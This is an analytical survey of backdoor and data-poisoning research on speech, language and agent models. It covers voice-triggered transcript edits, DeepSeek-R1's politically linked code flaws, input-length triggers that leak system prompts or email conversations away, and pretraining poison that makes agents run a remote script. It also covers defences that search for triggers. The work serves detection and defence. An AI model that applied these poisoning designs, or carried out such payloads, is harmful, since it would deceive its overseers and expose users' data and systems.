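The payload "I am hacked" is easy to notice, but the researchers also tried one that only added or removed a "not". This worked on 35% of the suitable clips, while the original model made the same change by mistake on 3.4%. Someone who read such a transcript without the recording would have little reason to suspect it. In another test, the model added a request for a bank transfer to the target's words, and the language models that received the transcripts often made the transfer in a simulated bank.

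A second speech model from an unrelated supplier would offer some protection. If it transcribed "I did not agree" where the suspect model transcribed "I did agree", the defender would know something was wrong without knowing whose voice was the trigger. Ordinary transcription errors would also cause disagreements, so comparing the two models would work best for a few important recordings.

The backdoor also made Whisper less accurate. For Dench's model, the share of wrong words rose from 6.7% to 13.2% on FLEURS, a standard set of recordings, though there were no false triggers. A buyer who compared the model with the original Whisper would notice the extra errors. Two Qwen2.5-Omni models, which combine speech and language, were far less selective. They produced the payload for an average of 19% and 26% of FLEURS recordings, so routine testing would probably expose them.

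Further fine-tuning on clean recordings removed the backdoor from Whisper but worked less reliably on Qwen. The researchers tested two voices and three sets of recordings. The table shows the backdoor's success rate before and after this fine-tuning.

| Model and target | Before | Parliamentary speeches | Celebrity recordings without the target | Celebrity recordings with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
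| Whisper, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

For Whisper, the clean data did not need to include the target's voice. The rare token "cf", by contrast, survived because clean text hardly ever contains it. A voice has much in common with other voices, so training on any speech may change the parts of the model the backdoor relies on. The Qwen results suggest that such training isn't always enough. The results cover only two voices, so it is unclear why the backdoor for Watts lasted longer.

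Software that disguises a speaker's voice also worked at first, and one method reduced the attack's success rate on Whisper to 7.3% for Patel and 3.4% for Watts. But an attacker who expected this defence could train the backdoor to withstand it, so disguising voices is less dependable than fine-tuning.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive groups

Researchers built all of these backdoors themselves. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) instead reports evidence from a publicly released model, DeepSeek-R1, a large open model that a Chinese company published in January 2025. CrowdStrike is an American firm that sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

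The firm gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with 121 versions of the standing instructions. One version might describe a coding assistant "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The firm collected five answers to every prompt, 30,250 in all, and had another language model rate their security. On 85 answers that a person had also rated, that model's ratings were correct about 91% of the time.

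The share of answers containing vulnerable code rose from 19% when the instructions mentioned no user to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports significantly worse code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases, it planned a detailed answer in its written reasoning and then refused.

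Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that the firm selected its most striking results, because it gives the rate for one very specific scenario but not for Tibet in general. The study's design supports this suspicion. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers (50 × 5). If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, the difference of 8.2 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.8. Among 120 versions that had no effect, one or two would show an increase that large by chance.

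Unlike the baseline, the Tibet prompt also mentions an industrial control system, which may lead to riskier code wherever the system is. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* summarises an earlier Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's tests and gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no group named. If both figures come from the same tests, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 points, barely more than one standard error.

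The effect was much larger for the militant group Islamic State. Tom's Hardware reports a rate of 42.1% and says the model refused 61% of such requests. Even if the 42.1% covers only the requests the model answered, roughly 100 of 250, the difference from 22.8% is more than three standard errors. But the model may have refused some kinds of task more often than others, so the two rates may not cover the same mix of tasks.

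### Explanations other than poisoning

These results could have several causes:

- *Deliberate training.* Somebody could have trained the model to write bad code for certain groups. CrowdStrike considers this unlikely.
- *A side effect of political training.* Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training a model to follow such rules may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things in general. CrowdStrike prefers this explanation and compares it to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones.
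- *Uneven training data.* The Washington Post suggested that the model may have seen far more good code from American projects than from Tibetan ones.
- *Reluctance to help.* A model trained to refuse requests from terrorists may sometimes write a poor answer instead of refusing. This could explain the Islamic State result without any reference to Chinese politics.

The published tests cannot separate these causes, because every place or group in the list of geopolitical phrases, apart from the United States, is politically sensitive in China. Testing Bhutan or Nepal would have helped, since neither is likely to have many more programming examples online than Tibet. If the model wrote equally poor code for all three, uneven data would be the more likely explanation.

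CrowdStrike also observed the effect, often more strongly, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. The tendency may therefore pass from one model to another through ordinary answers, whether or not anyone planted it.

The refusals are harder to attribute to chance. They probably result from the developer's own training on political subjects, which would make them the developer's policy rather than an attack on its data. The evidence for less secure code is weaker, and none of it suggests poisoned examples.

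None of the studies discussed here documents a confirmed case of group-targeted poisoning in a deployed model. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Washington Post that people had worried about sabotaged code "largely without evidence".

### Why average scores miss the difference

Suppose that a model writes flawed code for 30% of requests that mention Nepal and for 20% of all others. If one request in 100 mentions Nepal, the overall rate is 20.1%. That rise is too small to notice, as it would be for a hostile tone about one rare topic. Many standard programming tests never mention who the code is for, so the model's scores on them would not change.

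A paired test avoids this problem. The tester writes each request twice and changes only the user's group. For example, 200 programming tasks could each come in a version "for a clinic in Denmark" and a version "for a clinic in Nepal". With invented results, the answers might look like this:

| | Nepal version secure | Nepal version flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark version secure | 130 tasks | 30 tasks |
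| Denmark version flawed | 10 tasks | 30 tasks |

The model wrote flawed code for 60 of the 200 Nepal requests (30%) and 40 of the 200 Danish ones (20%). Both versions had the same result on 160 tasks, so only the other 40 are useful for testing whether the country made a difference. Only the Nepal version was flawed in 30 of these, and only the Danish version in 10. If the country made no difference, the split should be roughly even, and one at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

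The same rates would have been weaker evidence if the tester had used different tasks for the two countries, because one set of tasks might have been harder than the other. A gap this large would then arise by chance about 2% of the time.

A tester who compares Denmark with 50 other countries should expect two or three differences to reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. With a 0.2% threshold, the expected number of false alarms falls to about 0.1. Retesting the suspicious pairs on new tasks would remove most false alarms.

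A real difference still doesn't prove poisoning. The tester should give the same pairs to a clean control model or, if none exists, to models from other developers. If those models also write worse code for Nepal, the cause is probably something common to their training data. If only the suspect model does, poisoning becomes more plausible, but something else unusual in that developer's training could also explain the difference.

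Paired tests can also mislead when the two versions differ in more than the group. CrowdStrike compared a website for a Uyghur community, which repeatedly had severe security flaws, with a website for a football fan club, which had milder ones. The Uyghur request was deliberately complex and contained several suspected triggers, so the comparison can't show which difference led to the more severe flaws. Translated questions have a related problem, because most models are worse in some languages than in others.

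The tester also has to think of the right group. There are relatively few languages and countries to test, and including a stated employer is enough to catch a test model whose trigger is affiliation with the federal government. Trade words can be combined in far more ways, and nobody can test every voice. A company that deploys a model knows more about its users than an outside tester does, so it can build the pairs from the languages, workplaces and job titles in its own requests. A speech service can ask the people most likely to be targets to record a few test sentences.

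## Input length and ordinary file paths, 2025–2026

A backdoor aimed at a group depends on something the user writes or says. *MetaBackdoor*, introduced in May 2026 by researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft, instead uses the number of tokens in the input as its trigger, so any text of the right length can set off the payload. In another attack from 2026, the trigger is a file path containing a company's name, which can easily occur in requests from the company's employees. That attack also starts much earlier in training, by poisoning the web text from which a model first learns language.

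### How a model registers length

A language model processes text using attention, which lets each token draw on information from the others. Attention by itself ignores word order, so it would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same. Developers therefore add positional encoding, which gives the model information about each token's position.

Many open models use rotary positional embeddings (RoPE). Attention compares two tokens by multiplying a list of numbers from each, and RoPE first rotates each list by an angle that depends on the token's position. In the simplest case, the angles are iθ for position i and jθ for position j. Rotating both lists by the same extra angle doesn't change the result, so position affects the comparison only through (i − j)θ, which depends on the distance between the tokens.

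The largest distance between two tokens in a text of n tokens is n − 1. The model therefore receives information about the length of its input, and poisoned training data can link that information to a payload.

### Thresholds, bands and exact lengths

If L(x) is the number of tokens in the input, including the formatting that the software adds, the trigger can take three forms:

- a threshold, L(x) ≥ τ;
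- a band, τ₁ ≤ L(x) ≤ τ₂;
- an exact length, L(x) = τ.

An ordinary user can accidentally set off a trigger that fires when the input crosses a length threshold. A trigger that requires an exact length suits an attacker who can count a message's tokens before sending it.

The team fine-tuned four open models, with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters, to sort news articles into four topics. The main runs used 3,000 clean articles and 300 poisoned ones, which were ordinary texts that matched the trigger length and were labelled "World". The attack success rate (ASR) was above 96% for all three conditions. On Gemma-3-4B with an exact-length trigger, accuracy on other articles fell by less than one percentage point. The attack worked about equally well on Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Poisoning lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 5.6 points,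 which a buyer with a clean model for comparison might notice.

With 90 poisoned articles, the ASR averaged 91.4%, give or take 8.5 points. A clean model already assigns "World" to about a quarter of the articles, so the backdoor changed the answer for roughly 89% of the rest ((91.4 − 25)/75). Ninety articles are few, but they made up about 3% of this small training set.

A larger dataset would also contain many clean examples that meet the condition and teach the model to ignore it. To measure this, the team added correctly labelled articles of the trigger length. Increasing their number from 20 to 100 lowered the exact-length trigger's ASR from 96.9% to 78.1%, but the threshold trigger's only from 98.0% to 94.9%. The exact-length figures equal 31/32 and 25/32, so they may come from just 32 test articles, which would give the 78.1% figure a standard error of about 7 points.

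One hundred conflicting examples are still a mild test. The experiments do not cover a case such as a 50,000-example dataset in which half the inputs are longer than the threshold, where 25,000 examples would contradict the attacker's 90.

### Stretching the distances

A model trained on long poisoned articles might have learned something other than length, such as the way long articles are written. To test this, the team kept the texts fixed and changed the token positions given to the model. They used Gemma-3-4B with a backdoor threshold of 90 tokens, and articles of 30 to 60 tokens, which were too short to activate the backdoor.

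| Change to the positions | Articles labelled "World" |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| All positions raised by 40 | 24.2% |
| All positions raised by 80 | 24.2% |
| Distances doubled | 81.7% |
| Distances tripled | 100% |

Raising every position by the same amount had no effect because the distances between tokens stayed the same. Doubling those distances made a 50-token article span as many positions as one of about 100 tokens, and the payload appeared. The team reports no clean control for this test, so stretching may have pushed some articles towards "World" even without the backdoor.

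Another test added 50 empty tokens, which attention ignores, to 50-token articles. The share labelled "World" stayed at 26.7%, while real 100-token articles always got that label. The backdoor evidently responds to distances among the tokens the model reads rather than to the total size of the input.

A probe on the activations also separated long from short articles with an AUROC of 1.0 in every layer of the backdoored model. In a clean model trained on the same task, the AUROC fell to 0.90 by the last layers. Clean models therefore also retain much information about length, so finding this information does not show that a model is backdoored.

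### A blurred boundary

The models switched gradually around the chosen length. In one experiment, the payload was to reveal the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, once the input reached 64 tokens. The model revealed it in 15% of tests at 60 tokens, 55% at 63 and 100% at 67. Neighbouring positions have similar encodings, so a model has trouble telling 63 tokens from 64.

The same payload worked on instructions that the model had never seen, including random strings of characters, because the model had learned to copy whatever instructions it was following. Such a model could therefore reveal confidential instructions that a company adds after buying it.

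Length is also a weak signal compared with a rare token. When the team required both "cf" and a minimum length, the model at first also reacted to "cf" in shorter inputs. Extra training examples near the minimum length largely corrected this. In a separate test where length was the only trigger, such examples reduced false activations near the boundary but also lowered the success rate at the intended lengths.

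### Conversations that grow into the trigger

Each new message in a chat makes the model's input longer, so a conversation can cross a length threshold without anyone intending it. Unlike the conversation triggers of 2024, which required particular kinds of request in earlier turns, a length trigger requires only that the user keep sending messages.

The team simulated an assistant with access to email. The payload was a command to send the conversation to an outside address, and the team counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation.

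| Conversation length in tokens | Trials | Email command appeared | Conversation copied correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 to 700 | 46 | 37% | 37% |
| 700 or more | 32 | 78.1% | 75% |

The 75% figure comes from 32 trials, so its standard error is about 8 percentage points. The team calls the result a proof of concept because a real leak also depends on whether the surrounding software runs the command.

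Seven hundred tokens is about 500 words of English, and many assistants have longer standing instructions. A threshold this low would soon produce suspicious emails for a large share of users. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would need a much higher threshold, but these experiments did not test any in the tens of thousands of tokens.

### Retraining and three defences

The backdoor partly survived further training on clean data. The team used programming examples to plant the system-prompt leak in a model, then fine-tuned the model on news articles. The leak still worked in about 40% of tests. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor. This backdoor weakened more than the rare-token backdoors of 2020, possibly because clean text comes in many lengths.

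ONION, which deletes out-of-place words, had no suspicious words to delete. At its most aggressive setting, it shortened the average input from 100 tokens to 90 and lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 90.5%, because some inputs became too short to meet the length condition.

BAIT, which searches a model for unusually consistent output, flagged neither the length-triggered classifiers nor the clean ones. The trigger may not be the only reason it missed the poisoned ones, because the payload was a topic label that a clean classifier also produces often. BAIT might do better against a model that always sends an email to the same address.

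The version of STRIP used here mixes each input with other texts and measures the entropy of the answer's first word. Each added text is about 60 tokens long, so the mixture can cross the 90-token threshold even if the original input did not.

| Original length in tokens | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
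| 55–64 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Low entropy, STRIP's warning sign, appeared once the mixtures were well over 90 tokens, but none of the original inputs in this table contained the trigger. A filter built on these warnings would reject harmless short messages, though a defender who saw so many warnings could conclude that something was wrong with the model. STRIP would probably fail against an exact-length trigger, because adding 60 tokens to an input of the right length makes it too long to trigger the payload.

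### Repeating a test at several lengths

A defender could deliberately search for the length threshold that STRIP revealed by accident. *MetaBackdoor* suggests giving a model similar requests at controlled lengths and looking for abrupt changes in its behaviour. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* gives companies much the same advice, using 500 and 5,000 tokens as example lengths. Neither reports trying the test as a defence on a model with an unknown trigger. The measurements of leak rates at 60 to 67 tokens come close to such a test, but the people who made them already knew which lengths to check.

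Finding a length threshold should take few requests. A tester can start at 50 tokens, double the length ten times to reach 51,200, and send 20 requests at each of the eleven lengths, for a total of 220. Any threshold below 51,200 tokens would affect the requests at one or more of these lengths, provided that the backdoor still works on inputs far longer than its training examples. The tester could then narrow down the threshold with more tests between the last normal length and the first abnormal one.

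If the trigger is a band of lengths, the test lengths have to be closer together than the band is wide. A trigger that is one exact length is harder to find, but if lengths one token longer or shorter also activate it some of the time, testing every third length is enough. Covering inputs of up to 8,000 tokens would then require about 2,700 lengths, or roughly 53,000 requests at 20 per length.

The extra material has to be real text, since the model ignored empty tokens, and it should not change the meaning of the request. Clean models can also do worse on long inputs, so a gradual decline is weak evidence of poisoning, and comparison with a clean model would help show which changes are normal. The test setup must also include whatever the payload depends on. A model can't reveal standing instructions it doesn't have, and it may not write an email command if no email tool is connected.

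Poisoning is easier to detect with access to the training data. In the news experiments, 300 articles of the trigger length all had the same label, so a defender could have found the poisoning by tabulating labels by length.

### How many documents pretraining takes

These attacks poison fine-tuning data, which outsiders may have little access to. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses huge amounts of public web text that anyone can add to. Developers might hope that so much clean text would cancel the effect of a few poisoned pages.

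In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on more text. The trigger was a fixed phrase that made the models output gibberish.

By a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the smallest of these models needs 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The same 250 documents therefore make up a share of the largest model's data about 22 times smaller than their share of the smallest model's. If the attack required a fixed share of the data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need about 5,400 for the largest.

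Adding clean text may not weaken a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase, because the added text hardly ever contains that phrase. The trigger "cf" survived fine-tuning for the same reason. Clean examples that contain a common trigger do weaken a backdoor, as Yan and colleagues found when the trigger was the topic of Biden, so the near-constant number of poisoned examples may not extend to triggers based on topic or input length.

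Gibberish is also a payload that is easy for a model to learn and easy to notice. An attacker would usually want a more specific behavior, and the backdoor would have to survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

### An agent that runs a stranger's script

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested such a payload in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their target was an agent, a model whose answers other software runs as commands on the user's computer. The payload was a command that downloads a script from a fixed web address and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the harm can change long after training.

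The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, at most 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data for three further stages: fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with answers that software can check.

The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", the name of an AI company. The team invented all the paths. Both triggers are lexical, but a path can come from the victim's own request.

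The poisoned documents also came in two designs: sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the payload, and ordinary-looking technical texts that state the connection between trigger and payload as a fact. The factual texts worked far better. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, they reached 92.7% on the team's main measure, compared with 3.2% for the conversations.

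Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a learned way of answering but doesn't correct a false claim the model has learned about the world. Whether or not they are right, a filter that removes suspicious chat transcripts from web text would miss the more dangerous design.

The clean training stages made the backdoor easier to activate instead of removing it. Before these stages, the largest model averaged 30.2% with file paths, ranging from 1.3% to 85% across three training runs. After fine-tuning, it averaged 92.0%. A pretrained model has not yet been trained on the format in which an agent receives requests, so fine-tuning probably taught it how to act on what it had already learned. A safety test of the pretrained model alone could therefore miss such a backdoor.

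### One hit in 32 attempts

The 92.7% does not mean that the agent runs the command 92.7% of the time. Hu and colleagues gave the agent each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times, and counted a prompt as a success if the payload appeared at least once. Their appendix also gives the share of single attempts that produced it. These are the results for the factual texts after all stages of training, averaged over three runs:

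| Trigger | Parameters | At least one hit in 32 attempts | Single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The team argues that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and that the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a string on a web page that thousands of agents read. For a single request on a single computer, the right-hand column better reflects the risk, and the file path still works half the time in that column.

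The two columns also show that the payload rate varied widely between prompts. If every prompt with the rare string had a 1.8% chance of producing the payload on each attempt, about 44% of prompts would produce it at least once in 32 attempts (1 − 0.982³²). Only 10.5% did, and those prompts produced it in about 17% of attempts (1.8/10.5). A tester who knew the string would therefore be more likely to see the payload by trying 32 different prompts once each (44%) than by trying one prompt 32 times (10.5%).

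Attack success rose with model size for both triggers, but varied widely between runs. With file paths, success rates for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs. With the rare string, those for the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20%. The trend is clearest for file paths, where every run of the largest model had a higher success rate than any run of the two smaller ones. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from models with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

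### Different triggers in different requests

The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% reflects the requests as well as the triggers. The file paths appeared in requests to set something up. One asked the agent to start a group of servers "using the remote setup script", so downloading and running a script was close to what the user wanted. The rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks, such as checking which files had changed recently, and Hu and colleagues deliberately kept requests to download or install anything out of that set.

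The poisoned agent therefore had to choose a plausible command in one test and an absurd one in the other. Moving the rare string from an attached message to a random point in the request raised the result only from 10.5% to 12.5%. A fair comparison would test both triggers on the same requests.

The file-path result also lacks a close control. Unpoisoned models never produced the payload in any test, as expected, since they had never seen the attacker's address. A more informative test would give the poisoned agent the same set-up requests with another company's name in the path. Without that test, it is unclear whether the agent learned to react to Anthropic's paths, to company paths in general, or partly to requests for remote set-up.

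After fine-tuning, the agent produced the payload for 92.0% of requests with new paths and 92.2% of requests with paths from the poisoned documents, so it had at least learned more than a list of paths.

### When 250 documents were not enough

Hu and colleagues also trained five models with 250 poisoned documents each. Together, these models covered both triggers and all three sizes. None produced the payload in tests with about 1,000 prompts and 32 attempts at each.

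That doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because their attack makes a model produce gibberish, which requires no exact wording, while this one requires the agent to reproduce a particular command and address after several stages of clean training. The number of documents needed for this payload could still be nearly constant across model sizes, but much higher than 250.

The remaining runs are too erratic to settle the question. All of these used the rare string, with one training run per row:

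| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | At least one hit in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 20.0% |

For the largest model, 2,500 documents appeared to work slightly better than 50,000. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents, but models of that size averaged only 4.0% in the main experiments, which used about ten times as many documents. Separating the effect of the number of documents from chance would require several runs at each setting.

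Pretraining datasets are so large that even the 0.1% poison rate in the main experiments meant about half a million documents. An attacker would have to publish all of them where a web crawler would collect them, and they would have to pass the developer's filters.

### Clean inputs and possible filters

After fine-tuning, no poisoned agent produced the payload on 300 ordinary requests for commands. The poisoned agents also performed about as well as clean ones. The largest poisoned models chose the right first word of the command in 67.2% of cases, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, so a standard test of ability would not reveal the poisoning.

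Misfires were slightly more common on the rare-string tasks when a harmless identifier replaced the string, with at most 0.06% of attempts producing the payload. That rate could still expose the backdoor, because at 0.06% a tester who tried 5,000 such tasks would have a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once. The payload is easy to recognise because it is a command to run a script from an unknown address.

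Hu and colleagues argue that filtering the training data would be difficult, but they did not test any filter. A perplexity filter would not flag an ordinary path, and the documents vary widely in subject and form. But they all contain the same web address. A defender could search web documents for instructions to download and run a script, list the addresses used, count how often each occurs, and investigate the unfamiliar ones. Legitimate installation guides would supply much of that list, and an attacker's address that appears in only 2,500 documents might be hard to find.

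Safeguards can also be added to the finished agent, since the payload does no harm until software carries it out. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent may do, asking a person to confirm risky commands, and screening each command before it runs. They did not measure how well these precautions work, but none requires knowing the trigger. Removing every path that contains the company's name would also block the trigger, but it would make the agent useless for much of that company's work.

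A company can also test an agent with the company's own file paths, which outside testers are unlikely to include. If each attempt has a 50.9% success rate, five different set-up requests would have about a 97% chance of producing the payload at least once.

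## Searching a finished model for an unknown trigger, 2026

Auditors who have a model but not its training data can't count labels, look for clusters of poisoned examples or search for an attacker's web address. Anthropic's defection probes can flag a triggered prompt when one arrives, but they do not find the trigger beforehand.

Researchers can easily test a suspected trigger, but they have to suspect the right one first. In 2026, they drew candidates from the model's vocabulary, text the model had memorised, ready-made sets of prompts, and the changes fine-tuning had made to the parameters.

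### Working backwards from the payload

The older approach is trigger inversion. The defender picks an output y that an attacker might want, then searches for a short string t that produces it whatever prompt x it accompanies. The search minimises the average of

L(f(x + t), y)

over a set of ordinary prompts, where L is again the penalty for any output other than y. For a spam filter, which has two labels, two searches are enough. A chatbot has no such short list of outputs, so the defender has to guess the payload first. *The Trigger in the Haystack* adds that these methods cope badly with the vocabularies of modern language models, which often exceed 32,000 tokens.

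Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge found it hard to recover planted triggers from poisoned language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that gradient-based methods reached a recall of about 0.16 on a model called Pythia, where 1 would mean complete recovery. The organisers considered this comparable to sampling sentences at random. They also suggested comparing a fine-tuned model's parameters with those of the original, and two studies took up the idea in November 2026.

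### The *ToxScreen* models

Hughes and colleagues released *ToxScreen* in July 2026 to test trigger recovery under stricter conditions. Their auditor has the model's parameters and knows which payload to worry about, but has no training data, no clean model for comparison and no certainty that anyone poisoned the model. The roughly 800 backdoored models have between 1 and 70 billion parameters and cover five kinds of trigger:

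- the single token "pls";
- the phrase "the year is 2027", with 2026 in the clean examples;
- various ways of referring to Joe Biden;
- a request written in youth slang;
- any discussion of one person, Elon Musk.

The four payloads are complying with harmful requests, labelling a harmful message "safe", answering in a very negative tone, and speaking negatively about Musk. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the strongest backdoor of each type, with the rate on inputs without the trigger in brackets.

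| Payload | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| Labels harmful messages "safe" | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
| Negative tone | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Negative about Musk | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

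The success of the backdoors did not depend consistently on model size. The 8-billion-parameter model was the easiest to backdoor into complying with harmful requests and the hardest to turn into a bad safety filter. Some of the backdoors barely work, so no search that looks for the payload could find them.

### A sweep that already contained the answer

The most successful search in the benchmark was also the simplest. The team added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary. They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, in the position where the trigger had appeared during training, and ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

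A real auditor would not have had the trigger on the list. The sweep therefore shows that auditors can often recognise a trigger once they try it, which is much easier than finding one. Llama-3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include "pls" less than one time in five.

For a single-token trigger, the auditor can fix this by testing every token in the vocabulary. At 150 prompts per token, that takes about 19 million answers. A first pass with three prompts per token would need only 384,000, and a trigger that works 87% of the time would produce the payload in at least two of the three answers about 95% of the time. A phrase is much harder to find unless one of its words works by itself, as "OpenAI" did in the experiments by Li and colleagues. They also found that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference, so guessing the wrong position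 may matter less than the *ToxScreen* set-up suggests.

A first-place ranking can also mean very little, because random tokens may have the same effect. In one 4-billion-parameter model, the trigger for labelling harmful messages "safe" ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens changed the label too. The strongest backdoor of that type in the same base model misfired on only 1% of prompts without a trigger. If both figures describe the same poisoned model, it had probably learned to react to almost any stray token in that position. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests in 97% of cases, but half of the random tokens did so in more than 53%. The triggers for two other backdoors ranked only 23rd and 345th because many other tokens worked as well or better.

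Hughes and colleagues treat this general weakness as a warning sign in itself. If an auditor finds that any random token makes a model drop its refusals, that is a good reason not to deploy it, whether or not the cause is a backdoor.

### Why gradient search finds something else

A gradient search starts with a few arbitrary tokens, so it doesn't need a list of candidate triggers. It uses the model's parameters to estimate which replacements would make the payload more likely, tries the most promising ones and keeps the best. The standard version, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), is good at finding jailbreaks, strings that make an ordinary chat model comply with harmful requests.

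Hughes and colleagues tried three searches of this type, which found generic jailbreaks but never a planted trigger. Any string that produces the payload satisfies the search, and many such strings exist even in unpoisoned models. The planted trigger may also be hard to reach in small steps, because a string that shares one token with a long trigger may bring the model no closer to the payload.

An auditor who finds a working string therefore needs a way to tell a backdoor from a jailbreak. One proposed test is a curvature score, which measures how strongly a small change in the input alters the parameters' influence on a direction in the activations that marks refusal. When the model refuses a harmful request, the parts responsible for refusing are active and the score is high. A planted trigger makes the model bypass those parts, so the score drops. For example, a score of 50 without a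 candidate string and 10 with it would give a ratio of 0.2, which points to a backdoor. Jailbreaks mostly left the ratio close to 1, or at least well above the ratios for planted triggers.

Requiring both a high success rate and a low ratio removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the plotted result averages each model's triggers over several payloads, so it doesn't show how many individual triggers would pass. The method description also uses a threshold of 0.70, while the results use 0.80. A fair test would fix the threshold before applying it to new models.

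### Politicians and one businessman

When the trigger was a set of phrases about Joe Biden, the backdoor also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. These names had curvature ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, so they affected the refusal signal much as a planted trigger does. The model had apparently learned to react to prominent American politicians in general. This makes the backdoor easier to find, since testing the names of twenty politicians would probably expose it, but an auditor could easily misidentify the target.

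The Musk backdoor has no trigger word, and adding a random token to an unrelated question does not make the model talk about Musk. Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest attack in the benchmark because a token search cannot detect it, and neither can an auditor who does not already suspect the target.

A search through people is more likely to find this kind of trigger. An auditor could ask the model ten questions about each of 1,000 famous people, which takes 10,000 prompts, far fewer than the sweep's 3.6 million. Even with the weakest of these backdoors, 55% of the model's answers about Musk were negative, so he would stand out clearly unless the model gave negative answers about many of the others even without a backdoor. The method fails if the target is someone no list of famous people would include, such as a local official or an employee.

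Scores on ordinary tests of ability were another clue to poisoning. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to 10 percentage points, falling when the payload was harmful compliance and rising when it was a negative tone. But an auditor would need a clean version's score to notice the change, and under the benchmark's assumptions no clean version is available.

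### Microsoft's scanner takes its suspects from the model

Fine-tuned models sometimes memorise their training examples word for word. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft use this to obtain a list of suspects without guessing the trigger or the payload. Their scanner needs only the model files and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model nothing but the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. A poisoned model often responds with complete poisoned examples, including the trigger.
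2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidates and scores each one on three effects that a trigger tends to have inside the model.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to simple questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over a few ordinary prompts:

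γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D.

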